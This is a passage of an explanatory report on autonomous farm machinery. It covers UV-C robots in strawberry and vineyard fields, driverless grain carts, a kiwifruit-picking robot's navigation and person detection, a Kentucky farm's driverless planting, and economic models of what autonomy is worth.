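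The team tried the controller on a real robot in a polytunnel, a long plastic-covered greenhouse, and simulated the ultraviolet treatment. The method also includes small monitoring programs, generated from the safety requirements, that run while the robot works. If one detects a violation, it can sound an alarm or stop the robot. Rates measured from records of these events could eventually replace some of the assumed rates.

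### A stricter model and the case for an empty tunnel

Guevara and colleagues modelled the same robot and got much worse results. In their model, a person is at risk as soon as they come within 7 metres while the lamp is on. They calculated the chance that this would happen at least once while the robot treated five rows.

| Chance that an untrained person approaches | Sensors fail 10% of the time | Sensors fail every time |
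|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.8% | 20.8% |
| 100% | 88.7% | 93.0% |

These figures assume that the rest of the safety system works about as well as it realistically could. Even so, good sensors make little difference, because the model counts the exposure as soon as the person crosses the 7-metre line, before the robot can react. In the other model, the person still has 4 metres to walk after crossing that line, so the sensors may still prevent the injury.

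Injury depends on the dose of ultraviolet light, so neither line strictly separates safe from unsafe. If the lamps act roughly like a single small source, their light is more than five times as strong at 3 metres as at 7, so a person there receives the same dose in less than a fifth of the time. Someone could be harmed by standing at 8 metres for an hour but unharmed after stepping over the 7-metre line just before the lamp goes off. Guevara and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out exposure time and say that a more realistic one would need to include it.

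Wherever the line is drawn, they recommend controlling who can enter the tunnels during treatment, because no sensor is perfect. Working at night helps because most people have gone home. It requires no compromise for Thorvald, since the treatment works best in the dark anyway.

People may still be in the field after dark. Californian growers often pick wine grapes at night, and a moving light may attract a curious neighbour. A farmer can close off the ends of a tunnel, but many vineyards are open on all sides. A robot that relies on the field being empty also protects people less if someone does turn up.

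### Where the robots work

In 2021, Saga Robotics had eight robots treating British strawberries each night (Saga Robotics, *The 2021 light treatment season has started*, 2021). By 2025 it had more than 150 in Britain and the United States. The company says they drove more than 200,000 kilometres autonomously that season, three times as far as the year before, and were available for work 97% of the time (AgTechNavigator, *Saga Robotics logs record season across US and UK farms*, 2025).

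Those totals show that the robots can do regular commercial work, but they do not show how often the robots met people or whether they detected them. An opinion article in Science Norway about NMBU's work on robot safety similarly argues that safety cannot depend on "large operating-hour numbers".

Thorvald's largest British use is on strawberries grown on raised tables. Saga Robotics says the robot treats about 30% of that crop in 2026, for 15 growers. Fruitnet reported an earlier announcement that gave the share as about 20%. The company also says Thorvald is treating around 2,500 acres (1,000 hectares) of Californian vineyards this season. Growers there pay by the acre instead of buying the robots.

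Castoro Cellars, an organic winegrower on California's Central Coast, had used the robots for three years when it expanded their use to more than 600 acres (about 240 hectares) in May 2026, according to Wine Industry Advisor's *Castoro Cellars and Saga Robotics Expand “Farming with Light™” to 600 Acres* (2026). Bonterra, another organic winegrower, is piloting six robots on about 200 acres (80 hectares) in Mendocino County, further north. If the vines there needed weekly treatment, as strawberries do, each robot would have to cover nearly five acres a night.

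### The effect on mildew

Earlier research supports the claim that ultraviolet light suppresses mildew on strawberries. How much the commercial service helps is less certain, because most available figures come from Saga Robotics and its customers, who counted sprays and fruit rather than infected plants.

At The Summer Berry Company, a large strawberry grower, Saga Robotics reports 29 fewer spray passes in 2024, 38% less synthetic pesticide and a 4.5% higher yield. Elsewhere it claims pesticide reductions of 73% to 100% in strawberries. The pesticide figures may cover different chemicals, since a robot that controls mildew does not replace sprays against insects. Saga also says Castoro used no mildew sprays on one 100-acre vineyard.

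A grower who stops spraying and still sells the crop has good practical evidence that the treatment works. Comparing treated and untreated vines in the same vineyard and season is better than comparing with the previous year. Mildew varies with the weather, so a fall from one year to the next may not be due to the robot. Growers' own accounts are weaker evidence, including those from users of other machines. Beckstoffer Vineyards in Napa Valley began testing a different UV-C machine, the Helios, on about six acres in 2022 and now uses the technology on about 70, according to Vinetur's *Beckstoffer Expands UV Light Use in Napa Vineyards* (2026). The company describes stronger vines and less reliance on sprays.

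### The person in the field

People still prepare and supervise the robots' work, although Saga Robotics describes them as fully autonomous. A photograph published with Wine Industry Advisor's *Bonterra Organic Estates Pilots Autonomous “Farming with Light” Technology* (2026) shows three of the robots mapping a vineyard in daylight before their night-time treatment. Even with 97% availability, a fleet of 150 would have four or five robots out of action at any time, and people would have to repair them.

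Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that the robots "are designed to run without a driver", but that a person in the field currently controls them. The article does not specify whether that person steers the robots or only starts, watches and stops them. A person who only supervises the robots is close enough to notice a visitor the sensors have missed, if they can see the robot in the dark. Godwin also considers night work in an empty vineyard consistent with California's workplace rules, but the state's safety agency has not confirmed this.

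## Harvesting: driverless grain carts and a kiwifruit-picking robot

Thorvald treats plants after most workers have left, but people and machines share the field during harvest. Grain machinery makers automated the cart that carries the crop away before they automated the combine harvester that cuts it. Harvesting fruit is harder because a robot has to find, reach and detach each piece without bruising it. A New Zealand project that tried this with kiwifruit recorded in detail where its robots failed.

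### Why the cart came before the combine

A combine cuts the crop, threshes it and collects the grain in a tank. Stopping to empty the tank wastes harvesting time, so a tractor pulls a cart alongside while the combine keeps cutting. The combine unloads into the cart through a long pipe called the unloading auger, and the tractor then hauls the grain to a truck at the edge of the field.

The driver of the tractor that pulls the grain cart waits, follows the combine in a straight line for a few minutes, and drives to the truck. The job involves few decisions about the crop, but it occupies one person full-time in the busiest weeks of the year. AgWeb's *Smart Harvest* describes the crew of Geoffrey Ruth, who grows corn and soybeans on 3,300 acres (about 1,300 hectares) in Nebraska. Ruth drives the combine, his father drives the truck, and a retired truck driver usually drives the cart's tractor.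 After testing AGCO's OutRun kit for two harvests, Ruth wanted to buy one and move the third person to a truck.

The maker, PTx Trimble, which AGCO formed with Trimble, also makes an argument about timing. Its general manager claims in AgriTechTomorrow's *PTx Trimble Introduces Autonomous Retrofit Grain Cart For Mixed Fleets* (2024) that farmers harvest a third of the Midwest's acres late each year.

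A driverless cart is also easier to supervise than a driverless tillage tractor, because the combine's driver is already in the field. If the kit fails, someone can climb into the tractor and drive it, whereas a fault in a driverless combine would stop the whole harvest.

Kinze, an Iowa machinery maker, developed an earlier driverless cart. ASME's *Bringing in the Harvest with Driverless Tractors* describes how it positioned itself according to the combine driver's commands, and suggests that some farmers could be using it by the next harvest. AgWired's *Kinze Adds Features to Autonomous Harvest System* (2014) reports that Kinze had finished field-testing a version that could work with several combines and was "about ready to hit the fields". Ten years later, PTx Trimble was still recruiting test customers for OutRun in four states. A successful field test is therefore weak evidence that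 a product is close to ordinary use.

### Keeping the cart under the auger

The combine's driver uses a tablet to call the cart, which can approach from the front or the rear. According to PTx Trimble's *OutRun Harvest with Autonomous Technology* (2025), sensors on the combine and the tractor then line the cart up under the auger. The cart needs no electronics.

Matching the combine's speed is not enough. Suppose the combine travels at 6 km/h and the tractor at 5.8. The difference is less than 6 centimetres a second, but over a two-minute unloading the cart would fall almost 7 metres behind, and the grain would land on the ground. The tractor therefore has to correct its position as well as its speed. A simple controller could use this rule:

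tractor speed = combine speed − k × e

Here e is how far the cart is ahead of its proper place, and k sets how strongly the tractor responds. If k is 0.5 per second and the cart is 40 centimetres too far forward, the tractor slows by 0.2 metres per second and halves the error in about 1.4 seconds.

If the combine brakes sharply from 6 km/h and the tractor brakes equally hard half a second later, the cart ends up about 80 centimetres too far forward. A sensor that measures the gap directly can shorten this delay, because the tractor doesn't have to wait for a message from the combine.

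Away from the combine, the tractor plans its own route. It reuses its earlier tracks where it can, which limits the area of soil its wheels compact. Ruth told AgWeb's *No More Waiting* that the tractor also keeps to ground where the crop has already been cut. The combine's driver can draw no-go areas around terraces or holes above drainage pipes and mark zones where the tractor must slow down.

Those slow zones are useful because the cart can travel at up to 15 miles (24 kilometres) an hour, faster than Deere's tillage tractors. With the half-second delay and gentle braking assumed earlier for the ISO 18497 table, a tractor needs almost 15 metres to stop from that speed, but less than 5 metres from half that speed. A full cart pushing from behind could lengthen both distances.

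### When the signal drops

A tillage tractor that loses its data link can continue using a stored map, but a tractor pulling a grain cart beside a moving combine also needs to know where the combine is. If it loses the link, the safest response is probably to stop. If the combine is travelling at 6 km/h and unloading into the middle of the cart, its auger would pass the front edge of the stopped cart within about two seconds, and grain would spill until the combine's driver shut the auger off. Losing some grain is much better than letting the tractor follow an outdated estimate of the combine's position, since the combine might be turning towards it.

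PTx Trimble's account does not cover how the cart responds if its Starlink connection fails. Stopping away from the combine would mainly cause a delay. The tractor could also finish a trip it had begun if its position fix and obstacle sensors still worked and nobody needed to change its instructions.

### Who is in charge

The combine's driver supervises the cart. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Ties between Canadian startup, Nebraska U lead to new tech facility* reports that a farm manager can also plan the cart's paths and its waiting and unloading areas. The tractor responds to obstacles as it does in tillage, and alerts the combine's driver only if necessary. This spares the driver many interruptions, but the driver may not know that the cart has just encountered a person at the far end of the field.

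The cart cannot unload itself into a truck, so the truck's driver takes over at the unloading area, empties the cart and switches it back to driverless mode. The tractor is therefore, strictly speaking, semi-autonomous.

The handover also brings a person on foot close to the machine many times a day. The danger is that the combine's driver, perhaps half a mile away, calls the cart while the truck's driver is still beside it. The tractor has buttons on both sides to arm the system and to shut it down in an emergency. This arrangement suggests that the tractor cannot move until somebody on the ground has armed it, in which case the truck's driver controls the restart. But that protects only the person who presses the button, and a child standing behind the cart would still depend on the sensors or on somebody checking.

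### What the combine's driver still decides

OutRun leaves the combine's own steering and guidance unchanged. Many combines already follow a row by themselves and hold the header, the wide cutting unit at the front, at a set height, but the driver still has to choose that height. In soybeans, a header set too high leaves the lowest pods behind, and one set too low can pick up stones. Where wind has flattened the crop, the driver may have to lower the header and approach from another direction.

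The driver also controls how fast the crop enters the machine. Driving too fast overloads the threshing parts, so grain leaves the back with the straw. Crop from a damp patch can block the intake. The driver may hear the machine straining before that happens and slow down, but once the intake is blocked, somebody may have to shut off the engine and clear it by hand. Automation can help prevent overloading by measuring engine load and grain loss, but it cannot clear a blockage.

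The most urgent decision a combine driver faces is how to respond to a fire. Dry chaff collects around hot exhausts and bearings, and a driver who smells smoke has to stop, use an extinguisher and, if there is time, move the combine away from the standing crop. Heat sensors could detect some fires, but a driverless combine would still need a way to fight one before it spread to the field.

### Carts and combines in 2026

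Driverless carts are on sale, though in limited configurations. The Manitoba Co-operator described OutRun as preparing for a limited commercial release in September 2025. The Western Producer (2026) reports that the cart version, like the tillage one, is now available for the Fendt 900. The kit can handle corn, soybeans, wheat and most small grains on slopes of up to 15 degrees.

Each kit works with one combine. DTN's *A Look at AGCO's Autonomous Grain Cart* (2024) reports that AGCO demonstrated two driverless carts running at once, but more than a year later PTx Trimble still listed other combinations of carts and combines as future plans. A farm whose drivers now share two carts among three combines as needed would therefore have to change how it works.

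*Automation reaches new heights on farm* (Rance-Unger, 2026) describes a driverless tractor and cart at a large farm show in Saskatchewan, among new seeding machines that need tractors costing $850,000 or more. This setting suggests that the likely buyers are large farms, which can spread the cost of a kit over more acres and may have a second truck for the spare worker to drive.

Combine automation is most advanced in Japan, where the manufacturer Kubota began selling a model in 2024 that can harvest rice and wheat with nobody on board. A person must first drive it around the edge of the field, and someone must still watch from nearby while it works. Paddy fields suit such a machine because they are level and have clear edges.

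### Finding the way under a kiwifruit canopy

Kiwifruit vines grow over a pergola, a frame of posts, beams and wires that holds the leaves and fruit high enough for a small robot to pass underneath. The New Zealand project built a vehicle that drove under the vines and picked the fruit with four upward-reaching arms. Two universities, a research institute and the company Robotics Plus worked on it from 2014, mostly with government money. Jamie Bell, a member of the team, describes the work in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, a 2019 doctoral thesis that went online in July 2025. The harvesting tests date from 2016 to 2018, so they are more useful for understanding why the job is difficult than for judging what a current robot can do.

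Bell first tested whether the robot could use satellite positioning. He took two receivers along a route of about 400 metres through an orchard, stopping at every post. Both regularly lost their position under the leaves, so he ruled out satellite positioning as the main method of navigation.

A lidar that scans a single flat layer also worked badly. On uneven ground the layer hit the soil or the canopy after a short distance, and the posts were indistinguishable from the other points. Bell chose a lidar with 16 layers at different angles, so that some of them usually reached further down the row.

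His software groups neighbouring points into objects and discards those that are too wide, too short or too crowded together to be posts or trunks. It then pairs each remaining object with its nearest neighbour. Most of these pairs lie along the row, so the most common direction among them gives the direction of the row. The distance to the row's centreline is:

offset = (average position on left + average position on right) / 2

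Positions to the left are positive and those to the right negative. If the posts are on average 2.8 metres to the left and 2.2 metres to the right, the offset is 0.3 metres, and the robot must move that far left to reach the centre. It turns at a rate that depends on this offset and on the angle between its heading and the row.

Bell compared the software's answers with lidar images he had labelled by hand. The software was wrong by an average of 6 centimetres and 0.6 degrees, compared with 14 centimetres and 2.6 degrees for an older method that used a single layer. Actual driving was less precise, and in a later test a robot using the lidar strayed an average of 30 centimetres from the centre. The full-sized vehicle had about 1.4 metres to spare on each side in the narrowest rows it was designed for.

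The robot had more trouble at the ends of rows. It detected an end by the absence of leaves overhead, and after 10 kilometres of testing it made a mistake when rain and hanging leaves covered the lidar. Bell then required five consecutive readings before the robot would turn. In its first 18 turns, the full-sized vehicle came within 20 centimetres of a post six times. After Bell added a rule that tightened turns near posts, it completed 36 turns without coming that close. The robots drove about 30 kilometres in all, including more than 10 without a detected error after Bell stopped changing the software.

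### Why one sensor failed at driving and worked for picking

Bell also tested a time-of-flight camera, which had worked well when it pointed up at the fruit. When he pointed it along the row, it returned no distance for many posts and trunks. In apple orchards, where the trees form walls and let in more daylight, it measured no distances even under cloud. Sunlight contains the same near-infrared light that the camera emits, so it can mask the reflection. A thick kiwifruit canopy provides enough shade for the camera to measure fruit less than a metre away.

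He rejected a cheap webcam because its images blurred as the robot moved. It also had no trigger input to make two cameras capture images at the same instant, which stereo vision needs on a moving vehicle. He kept thermal cameras and radar as options for detecting people, although radar gives less detail than some other sensors.

### Finding the fruit

The project's first picking robot had an upward-facing stereo camera under each arm. In 2016 its software identified kiwifruit by colour and shape. In images containing 216 fruit, it found 111 and reported 369 that did not exist. Adding a neural network to check each candidate cut the false reports to four in a similar set of images, but the software still found only about half the fruit.

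Later neural networks could also outline wires and branches, which the arms had often hit. But the share of fruit the robot picked rose only from 51.5% in 2016 to 56% in 2018, partly because the robot took one pair of images and then picked several fruit. Kiwifruit lean on each other in clusters, so removing one can move the next, and the whole canopy rises as it loses weight.

The larger problem was that the robot could not reach some of the fruit. Bell examined the fruit it had left behind, which was 35% of the crop, and judged that wires, branches or beams blocked 67% of that fruit. By that estimate, about 23% of the whole crop was out of reach, so even perfect software could not have met the project's goal of picking more than 80%.

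### Reaching around a branch

Bell built a second robot to test a different arm. The first robot's arms could reach the fruit only from directly below. The new arm had five joints. It stayed low while extending, rose in front of the fruit, and then reached forward over any branch underneath. The robot's time-of-flight camera imaged the fruit from the side.

To choose a way of detaching the fruit, he tried six by hand, 30 times each. Pulling took the most force and shook other fruit to the ground. Twisting and cutting left pieces of stem, which can puncture other kiwifruit in the bin. Holding the fruit still and pushing the stem sideways about a centimetre above the fruit worked cleanly. The motor needed to be strong rather than fast, since the device detached all 20 fruit with the most powerful gearing but only two of 20 with the fastest.

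Bell then tested each mechanism on 213 fruit in about 4 square metres of canopy to see how many it could get into position to pick. The first robot's mechanism could reach 66% and the new one 81%. A version with cameras on the gripper could reach 77%, because the cameras made it bulkier. These figures are upper limits, since a person guided the mechanism. To pick 80% of the crop, the new robot would have to pick almost every fruit it could reach.

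### How much fruit the robots picked

The second robot picked 53 fruit in its first test and failed on 25. The most common cause of failure was bad aim, which put the stem pusher too high or too low ten times. Bell changed the software to aim nearer the top of the fruit. In the next test, the robot picked 60 and failed on 14, three of them because of bad aim.

The second robot succeeded with 74% of the fruit it tried to pick across the two tests. This is not directly comparable with the first robot's 56%, which is a share of all the fruit in the canopy. Bell had also trained the second robot's software to select fruit that was close and unobstructed. If the robot could reach 81% of a crop and succeeded with 81% of that fruit, as in its second test, it would pick about 66% of the total.

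Damage was a more serious weakness. The first robot damaged 11.4% of the fruit in 2016. In 2018 it picked 56% and dropped another 9%, or about one in seven of the fruit it removed. Human pickers also damage some kiwifruit, but *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* notes that they do not commonly lose fruit by dropping it. The thesis cites a downgrade rate of 6% to 14% for machines that shake apples from the tree and catch them. The second robot has no comparable damage figure, but it knocked off or hit neighbouring fruit nine times in its two tests.

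The project's target was one fruit a second for each arm. The thesis gives no measured speed for the second robot and recommends timing future tests. Grippers from other research teams took 22, 9 and 4 seconds a fruit. The fastest picked 94% successfully, but Bell expected it to disturb neighbouring fruit in a cluster.

A hectare with as many fruit per square metre as the patch he examined would hold more than 500,000. Four arms working at the target speed would need about 37 hours to attempt to pick them all. If each arm took 4 seconds per fruit, they would need about 148 hours, the same as one person picking a fruit every second. A robot that slow could still be profitable if it were cheap and ran day and night, but kiwifruit growers avoid picking at night because condensation makes the fruit damp.

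Abundant Robotics, a Californian firm whose machine picked apples by suction, closed in 2021 even though the machine had worked in commercial orchards. Suction would suit kiwifruit less well than apples because, like pulling, it can shake the canopy.

### A safety case without a farm standard

Because the first robot's 1.9-tonne vehicle could crush a person, the team had to show how it would protect people. ISO 18497 was still in preparation. Standards for driverless factory vehicles existed, but the team concluded that their safety systems could not cope with the variety of an orchard. The team therefore used the general machinery standard, ISO 13849.

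Bell judged that a collision could cause serious injury and that people would often be near the machine, so the required performance level depended on whether they could avoid the danger. During the project they usually could, because the vehicle was fairly slow and the open pergola offered several ways out, so the required level was d. On a commercial orchard, untrained pickers or curious visitors might not understand how the robot would move, and fewer people would be watching it. People would be less able to avoid the danger there, so the required level rose to e, the highest.

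One of his detectors relied on the high-visibility vests that everybody near the robot had to wear. Their reflective strips return far more laser light than leaves or posts do, so the software could pick them out by brightness. The distance at which a beam is certain to hit a strip is approximately:

r = w / (2 × tan(α / 2))

Here w is the strip's width and α is the angle between neighbouring beams. For a 5-centimetre strip and an angle of 0.8 degrees, r is about 3.6 metres. In tests with 863 views of people in vests, the detector found everyone within 4 metres and became less reliable beyond that. It gave no false alarms in more than 20,000 lidar scans of an orchard.

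Bell considered this range more than sufficient because the vehicle could stop within 1.4 metres. But he measured that distance at 1.4 metres per second, less than half the vehicle's top speed of 3 metres per second. At top speed, the vehicle would need between 3 and 6.4 metres to stop, depending on how much of the measured distance was reaction time and how much was braking, so the vest detector might respond too late.

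It also can't find someone whose vest is missing or hidden, so Bell trained neural networks to find people without relying on vests. He counted a person as found if the software outlined more than half of that person.

| Sensor data | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar distance | 642 | 77 | 101 | 11% |
| Lidar distance and brightness | 598 | 126 | 11 | 17% |
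| Camera image | 267 | 18 | 2 | 6% |

The camera and lidar results come from different sets of images, so the table does not show that cameras are generally better. Nearly all the false alarms in the first row came from one rubbish bin, an object that was not in the training data.

Another network sorted camera images by whether they showed a person in the robot's path, a person elsewhere, or nobody. It was right 99.4% of the time on stored test images but performed poorly in an orchard, where it made only two detections in 300 images for people outside the path. Bell suspected that the training images did not represent field conditions.

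Bell's proposed design runs the camera and lidar detectors separately and compares their results. For example, if another detector finds a person within 4 metres but the vest detector does not, the person may not be wearing a vest, and the robot should stop. A safety controller rated at level e would make the comparison, but the rating would cover only faults in the controller, not the failure of every detector to find a person. Bell also recommended keeping people away from the robot during commercial work and considering smaller, lighter vehicles.

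## A Kentucky farm that planted its crop without drivers, and what autonomy is worth to a farm

Quint Pottinger grows corn, soybeans and small grains near New Haven, Kentucky, where his family has farmed since 1788. In spring 2026 he planted with a driverless tractor, and Morgan (2026), in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously*, calls him the first American farmer to plant a whole crop this way. His experience gives some idea of what autonomy is worth to a farm, although nearly all the figures are ones he gave the farm press.

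### Two large tractors replaced by a small one

Three years of drought had forced Pottinger to cut spending on fertiliser and staff. He told the Kentucky broadcaster KET, in *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*, that he searched the internet for farm autonomy in July 2025 and found Sabanto, a company in Ames, Iowa, that makes retrofit kits. His father thought the technology was at least ten years away, but after watching a demonstration for ten minutes, he told his son to make it work.

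Pottinger sold two 40-foot (12-metre) planters, the two large tractors that pulled them, and a combine. He replaced the planting equipment with a 135-horsepower John Deere tractor, a Sabanto kit and a 20-foot planter that sows eight rows of corn. *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) puts the tractor and kit at $190,000, including $70,000 for the kit, and the planter at $90,000. These prices add up to $280,000, but No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel* puts the total at about $200,000, compared with an estimated $750,000 for the old equipment.

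The kit includes satellite receivers, cameras and infrared obstacle sensors. It normally gets positioning corrections over the mobile network and can use Starlink as a backup. Sabanto has 200 to 300 kits in use in the United States, Canada and Australia, for work such as tilling, seeding and mowing turf. Miller cites an estimate that fewer than 50 American farmers were planting autonomously in spring 2026.

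Pottinger began in autumn 2025 with 500 acres (about 200 hectares) of wheat, rye and barley. Bad weather damaged 30 of those acres. In spring the tractor planted about 840 acres (340 hectares) of corn in ten and a half days, according to KET. Morgan puts the total area of row crops at 2,000 acres (about 810 hectares) and reports that the tractor typically ran from 6 a.m. to midnight.

The corn figures work out to 80 acres a day. No-Till Farmer gives an average of about 100, which is possible if that average excludes lost time. AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter* describes 12-hour days at about 10 acres an hour, but a 20-foot planter moving at 3.5 miles an hour can cover only 8.5 acres an hour, even if it never turns.

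### Why planting is harder than tillage

A tillage tool only has to loosen the soil, but each row unit on a planter has to cut a slot, drop seeds one at a time at even spacing and cover them at the right depth. Seeds planted too shallow may dry out, and those planted too deep may come up late or not at all. The farmer may not see the mistake until the crop emerges a week or more later, when replanting takes more seed and leaves a shorter growing season.

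One blocked row can leave a lot of ground unplanted before anyone notices. At 2.8 miles an hour, an eight-row planter covers about 23 acres in four hours, after deducting 15% for turns. If one row is blocked throughout, nearly 3 acres will have no seed, in strips 30 inches (76 centimetres) wide. Somebody also has to refill the planter with seed.

In spring, Pottinger's planter did not place seed deep enough or evenly enough at 3.5 miles an hour, so he slowed the tractor to 2.8. The field took an hour and a half longer, but no driver had to sit through the extra time. He also chose air bags to press the row units into the soil, because they give more easily than hydraulic cylinders when a unit hits a buried rock.

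### Watching the planter from a distance

Pottinger checked the planting with equipment from Precision Planting, an AGCO brand. A monitor in the cab collects readings on seed rate, spacing, depth and contact with the soil. Software called Panorama shows him the same display on an iPad and alerts him when the monitor registers a fault. He can then change a setting remotely, let the tractor continue, or send it to a chosen spot for someone to inspect the planter.

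Precision Planting did not design Panorama for driverless machines. Miller describes Pottinger as the link between the planter's alerts and the tractor. The monitor could detect a blocked row, but Pottinger had to decide what to do about it. If a row blocked after his last check at about 11 p.m. and the alert did not wake him, the tractor might have kept planting with seven rows until it stopped for the night.

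In November 2026 Sabanto added support for the same type of monitor, according to High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026). Such a connection could remove some of the delay. Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026), which draws on a press release, describes a precision sprayer that sends data to the tractor over its internal network. The tractor then adjusts its speed and the sprayer's height without waiting for a person. A planter connected this way could slow the tractor when seed depth became uneven, as Pottinger did himself.

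### The work that remained

Before planting began, Pottinger planned for someone to visit the tractor three times a day. Whoever arrived from that direction in the morning would check the seed and add fuel, Pottinger would look at the machine at noon, and the nearest person would check it in the evening. Pottinger would make the last check from home. Sabanto recommends a check every four hours. At first Pottinger felt he had to look every five minutes, but he checked less often as he came to trust the alerts.

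He learned in autumn to plan refills. At first he added fuel and seed whenever they ran low, which led to separate stops. He then limited the acres the tractor would cover before stopping, so that it needed seed, fuel and maintenance at the same time.

The tractor also needs Pottinger's permission to move between neighbouring fields. It sends him views from its four cameras, and he confirms that the way is clear. It cannot legally drive itself on public roads, so he gave up some of his rented or owned land and kept other fields that he might otherwise have dropped. The farm is now in three blocks, and he expected to move the tractor by road only three or four times.

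Most of the faults he has described are limitations of the system. It cannot reverse, so people have to plant the corners, and the "entire crop" was not quite driverless. If someone takes over mid-job, they must return the tractor to the exact place where it stopped before it can continue.

### How much of the saving came from autonomy

Pottinger estimates that planting now costs $828 an hour, compared with $2,800 with his old machines. He based the new figure on 304 hours of work, which comes to about $252,000, nearly the whole price of the equipment. He therefore seems to have charged most of that price to a single spring, although the machines should last for years. Cost per acre would also be a better comparison than cost per hour, because slower machines spread the same annual cost over more hours and so look cheaper by the hour.

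His other figures are hard to reconcile. AgWeb reports a gain of $400,000 in equipment efficiency and a saving of $500,000, but the saving looks like the half-million dollars he hoped to raise by selling machines, which would be a one-time gain. He told KET that he had saved about $300,000 in interest. At 8%, saving that much in a year would mean avoiding a loan of nearly $4 million, which is very large for a farm of this size, so the figure may cover several years.

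He might also have saved much of the money by buying smaller equipment and keeping a driver. Shockley, Dillon and colleagues (2021), in *How Will Regulation Influence Commercial Viability of Autonomous Equipment*, modelled a 2,100-acre Kentucky grain farm and calculated that the most profitable conventional machines would be a 130-horsepower tractor and an eight-row planter, almost exactly what Pottinger bought. Allowing 30% for turns and other lost time, a driver working 13 hours a day at 5 miles an hour could plant about 110 acres a day with that planter, or 2,000 acres in a little over 18 days. Pottinger needed 22 or 23 days with two large planters.

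Autonomy freed the driver for other work and let the planter run slowly for long hours. In autumn 2025 it let two people return to the harvest, which helped convince Pottinger that he could manage with one combine. But the farm changed its tractor, planter, speed and working hours together, so its results cannot show how much each change contributed. Pottinger was pleased with how the corn came up, but a good stand does not guarantee a good yield. A season of planting also does not show how reliably the tractor detects people.

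### What economists expect autonomy to earn

Economists use models to compare farms that differ only in their machines. Most use linear programming, which finds the most profitable plan that a farm's land, labour and machines allow:

maximise c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …

subject to aᵢ₁X₁ + aᵢ₂X₂ + … ≤ bᵢ for every resource i

Each X is the area under one plan, such as corn planted in April and harvested in October, and each c is that plan's return per hectare. Each a is the amount of a resource, such as labour, that a hectare needs, and b is the amount available. A driverless tractor needs less labour per hectare and can work more hours a day, but it adds to the farm's fixed costs.

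Shockley and colleagues compared the conventional machines on their Kentucky farm with 38-horsepower tractors that cost $31,648 each, including the autonomous equipment. They assumed that the small tractors could work 22 hours a day and needed a person for 10% of that time. Two of these tractors raised the farm's net return by 4.1%, or about $14 an acre ($34 a hectare). A 500-acre farm gained almost $33 an acre, because it had less land over which to spread the cost of a larger conventional tractor.

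The gain on the larger farm rose to 20.8% when the researchers added a 7% higher yield from less compacted soil and a 10% saving on inputs such as seed and herbicide. Those two assumptions therefore matter much more than the labour saved. The 7% comes from an earlier publication's estimate of the yield lost to compaction in Kentucky, so it assumes that small tractors avoid the whole loss. A 135-horsepower tractor like Pottinger's is much heavier than the one in the model and might avoid less of that loss.

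The model also included only about $12,000 for the autonomy equipment on each tractor, whereas Sabanto charges $70,000. For two tractors, the difference would be about $116,000, or $11,600 a year over ten years before interest, which would cut the $28,500 annual gain by about 40%. The University of Kentucky's *UK Ag Study Affordability Will Determine Autonomous Machinery Adoption* describes an earlier version of the model, which gave a break-even price of $26,000 for the tractor alone. On a 2,100-acre farm, the controls could be worth up to $160,000 if yields and efficiency also rose.

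### Why large driverless tractors lose money in Indiana

In *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines*, Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025) reached a less favourable result for large machines. They modelled a 2,610-hectare corn and soybean farm in Indiana that either hired drivers at $30 an hour or added autonomy to its two tractors, sprayer and combine and paid a fee for every hectare of each driverless operation.

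| | Best case for autonomy | Most likely in the short term |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost per machine | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Fee per hectare for each operation | $2.47 | $7.41 |
| Field efficiency compared with a driver | 100% | 80% |
| Working hours a day | 21 | 18 |
| Change in annual return per hectare | −$7.70 | −$63.41 |
| Change without the fee | +$15.02 | +$4.68 |

The farm with drivers hired only 1,536 hours of labour a year, which at $30 an hour costs less than $18 a hectare. Autonomy could not save more than that in wages, and the fee alone cost about $23 a hectare in the best case and $68 in the more likely one. A farmer on the podcast Ag Geek Speak put the current fee for what appears to be Deere's system at $4 an acre, or $9.88 a hectare. That is higher than either fee in the table.

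Strine and colleagues calculate that, even in the best case, autonomy would pay only if labour cost more than $44 an hour. A simple check gives the same answer. In the best case, the farm loses $7.70 on each of 2,610 hectares, or about $20,100 in all, and saves 1,469 hours of hired labour. It would break even if each of those hours cost about $14 more than the assumed $30. The same calculation for the more likely case gives a break-even wage of nearly $150 an hour.

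Autonomy is worth much more if the farmer cannot hire anyone. In the model, a farmer working alone with conventional machines could plant only 1,084 of the 2,610 hectares, and adding autonomy raised the annual return by at least $1,550 per hectare across the whole farm. That comparison is extreme because it leaves the farmer paying for a full set of machines while more than half the land lies idle. In practice, the farmer could sell some machines or pay a contractor.

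A farmer with autonomous machines could also take on more land. In the more likely case, the expanded farm earned $107,000 more than an expanded conventional farm. But when the researchers allowed for the extra wear on the machines, it earned $85,000 less.

The size of the machines explains part of the difference between Kentucky and Indiana. Autonomy hardware costs about the same on any size of tractor, which favours large machines, but a small tractor lets the farmer replace expensive equipment with cheaper equipment. *Economics of Small vs Large Scale Production Platforms in Row Crop Agriculture* (Herron, 2025) compared the two approaches, and Strine and colleagues report that small machines had lower costs than large autonomous ones in grain production. James Lowenberg-DeBoer worked on both the Kentucky and Indiana studies, so they are not fully independent.

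Large, rectangular fields also favour autonomy, because people spend less time moving machines and setting them up. But making large fields even larger helps little. Increasing them from 54 to 81 hectares changed the Indiana results for autonomy by less than 20 cents a hectare. Pottinger's creeks and hillsides are harder to work around, and he could reduce travel only by changing which land he farmed.

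### What supervision and speed limits cost

Shockley and colleagues also tested what would happen if the law required constant supervision on site or limited driverless tractors to 2 miles an hour, as they understood California's rules to do. The table leaves out the assumed gains in yield and inputs.

| Rule | Driverless tractors needed | Net return compared with conventional machines |
|---|---|---|
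| No restriction | 2 | +4.1% |
| One supervisor for all tractors | 3 | +3.0% |
| One supervisor for each tractor | 2 | +1.6% |
| Limit of 2 mph | 4 | −2.1% |
| One supervisor for all, and 2 mph | 5 | −4.1% |
| One supervisor for each, and 2 mph | 4 | −11.2% |

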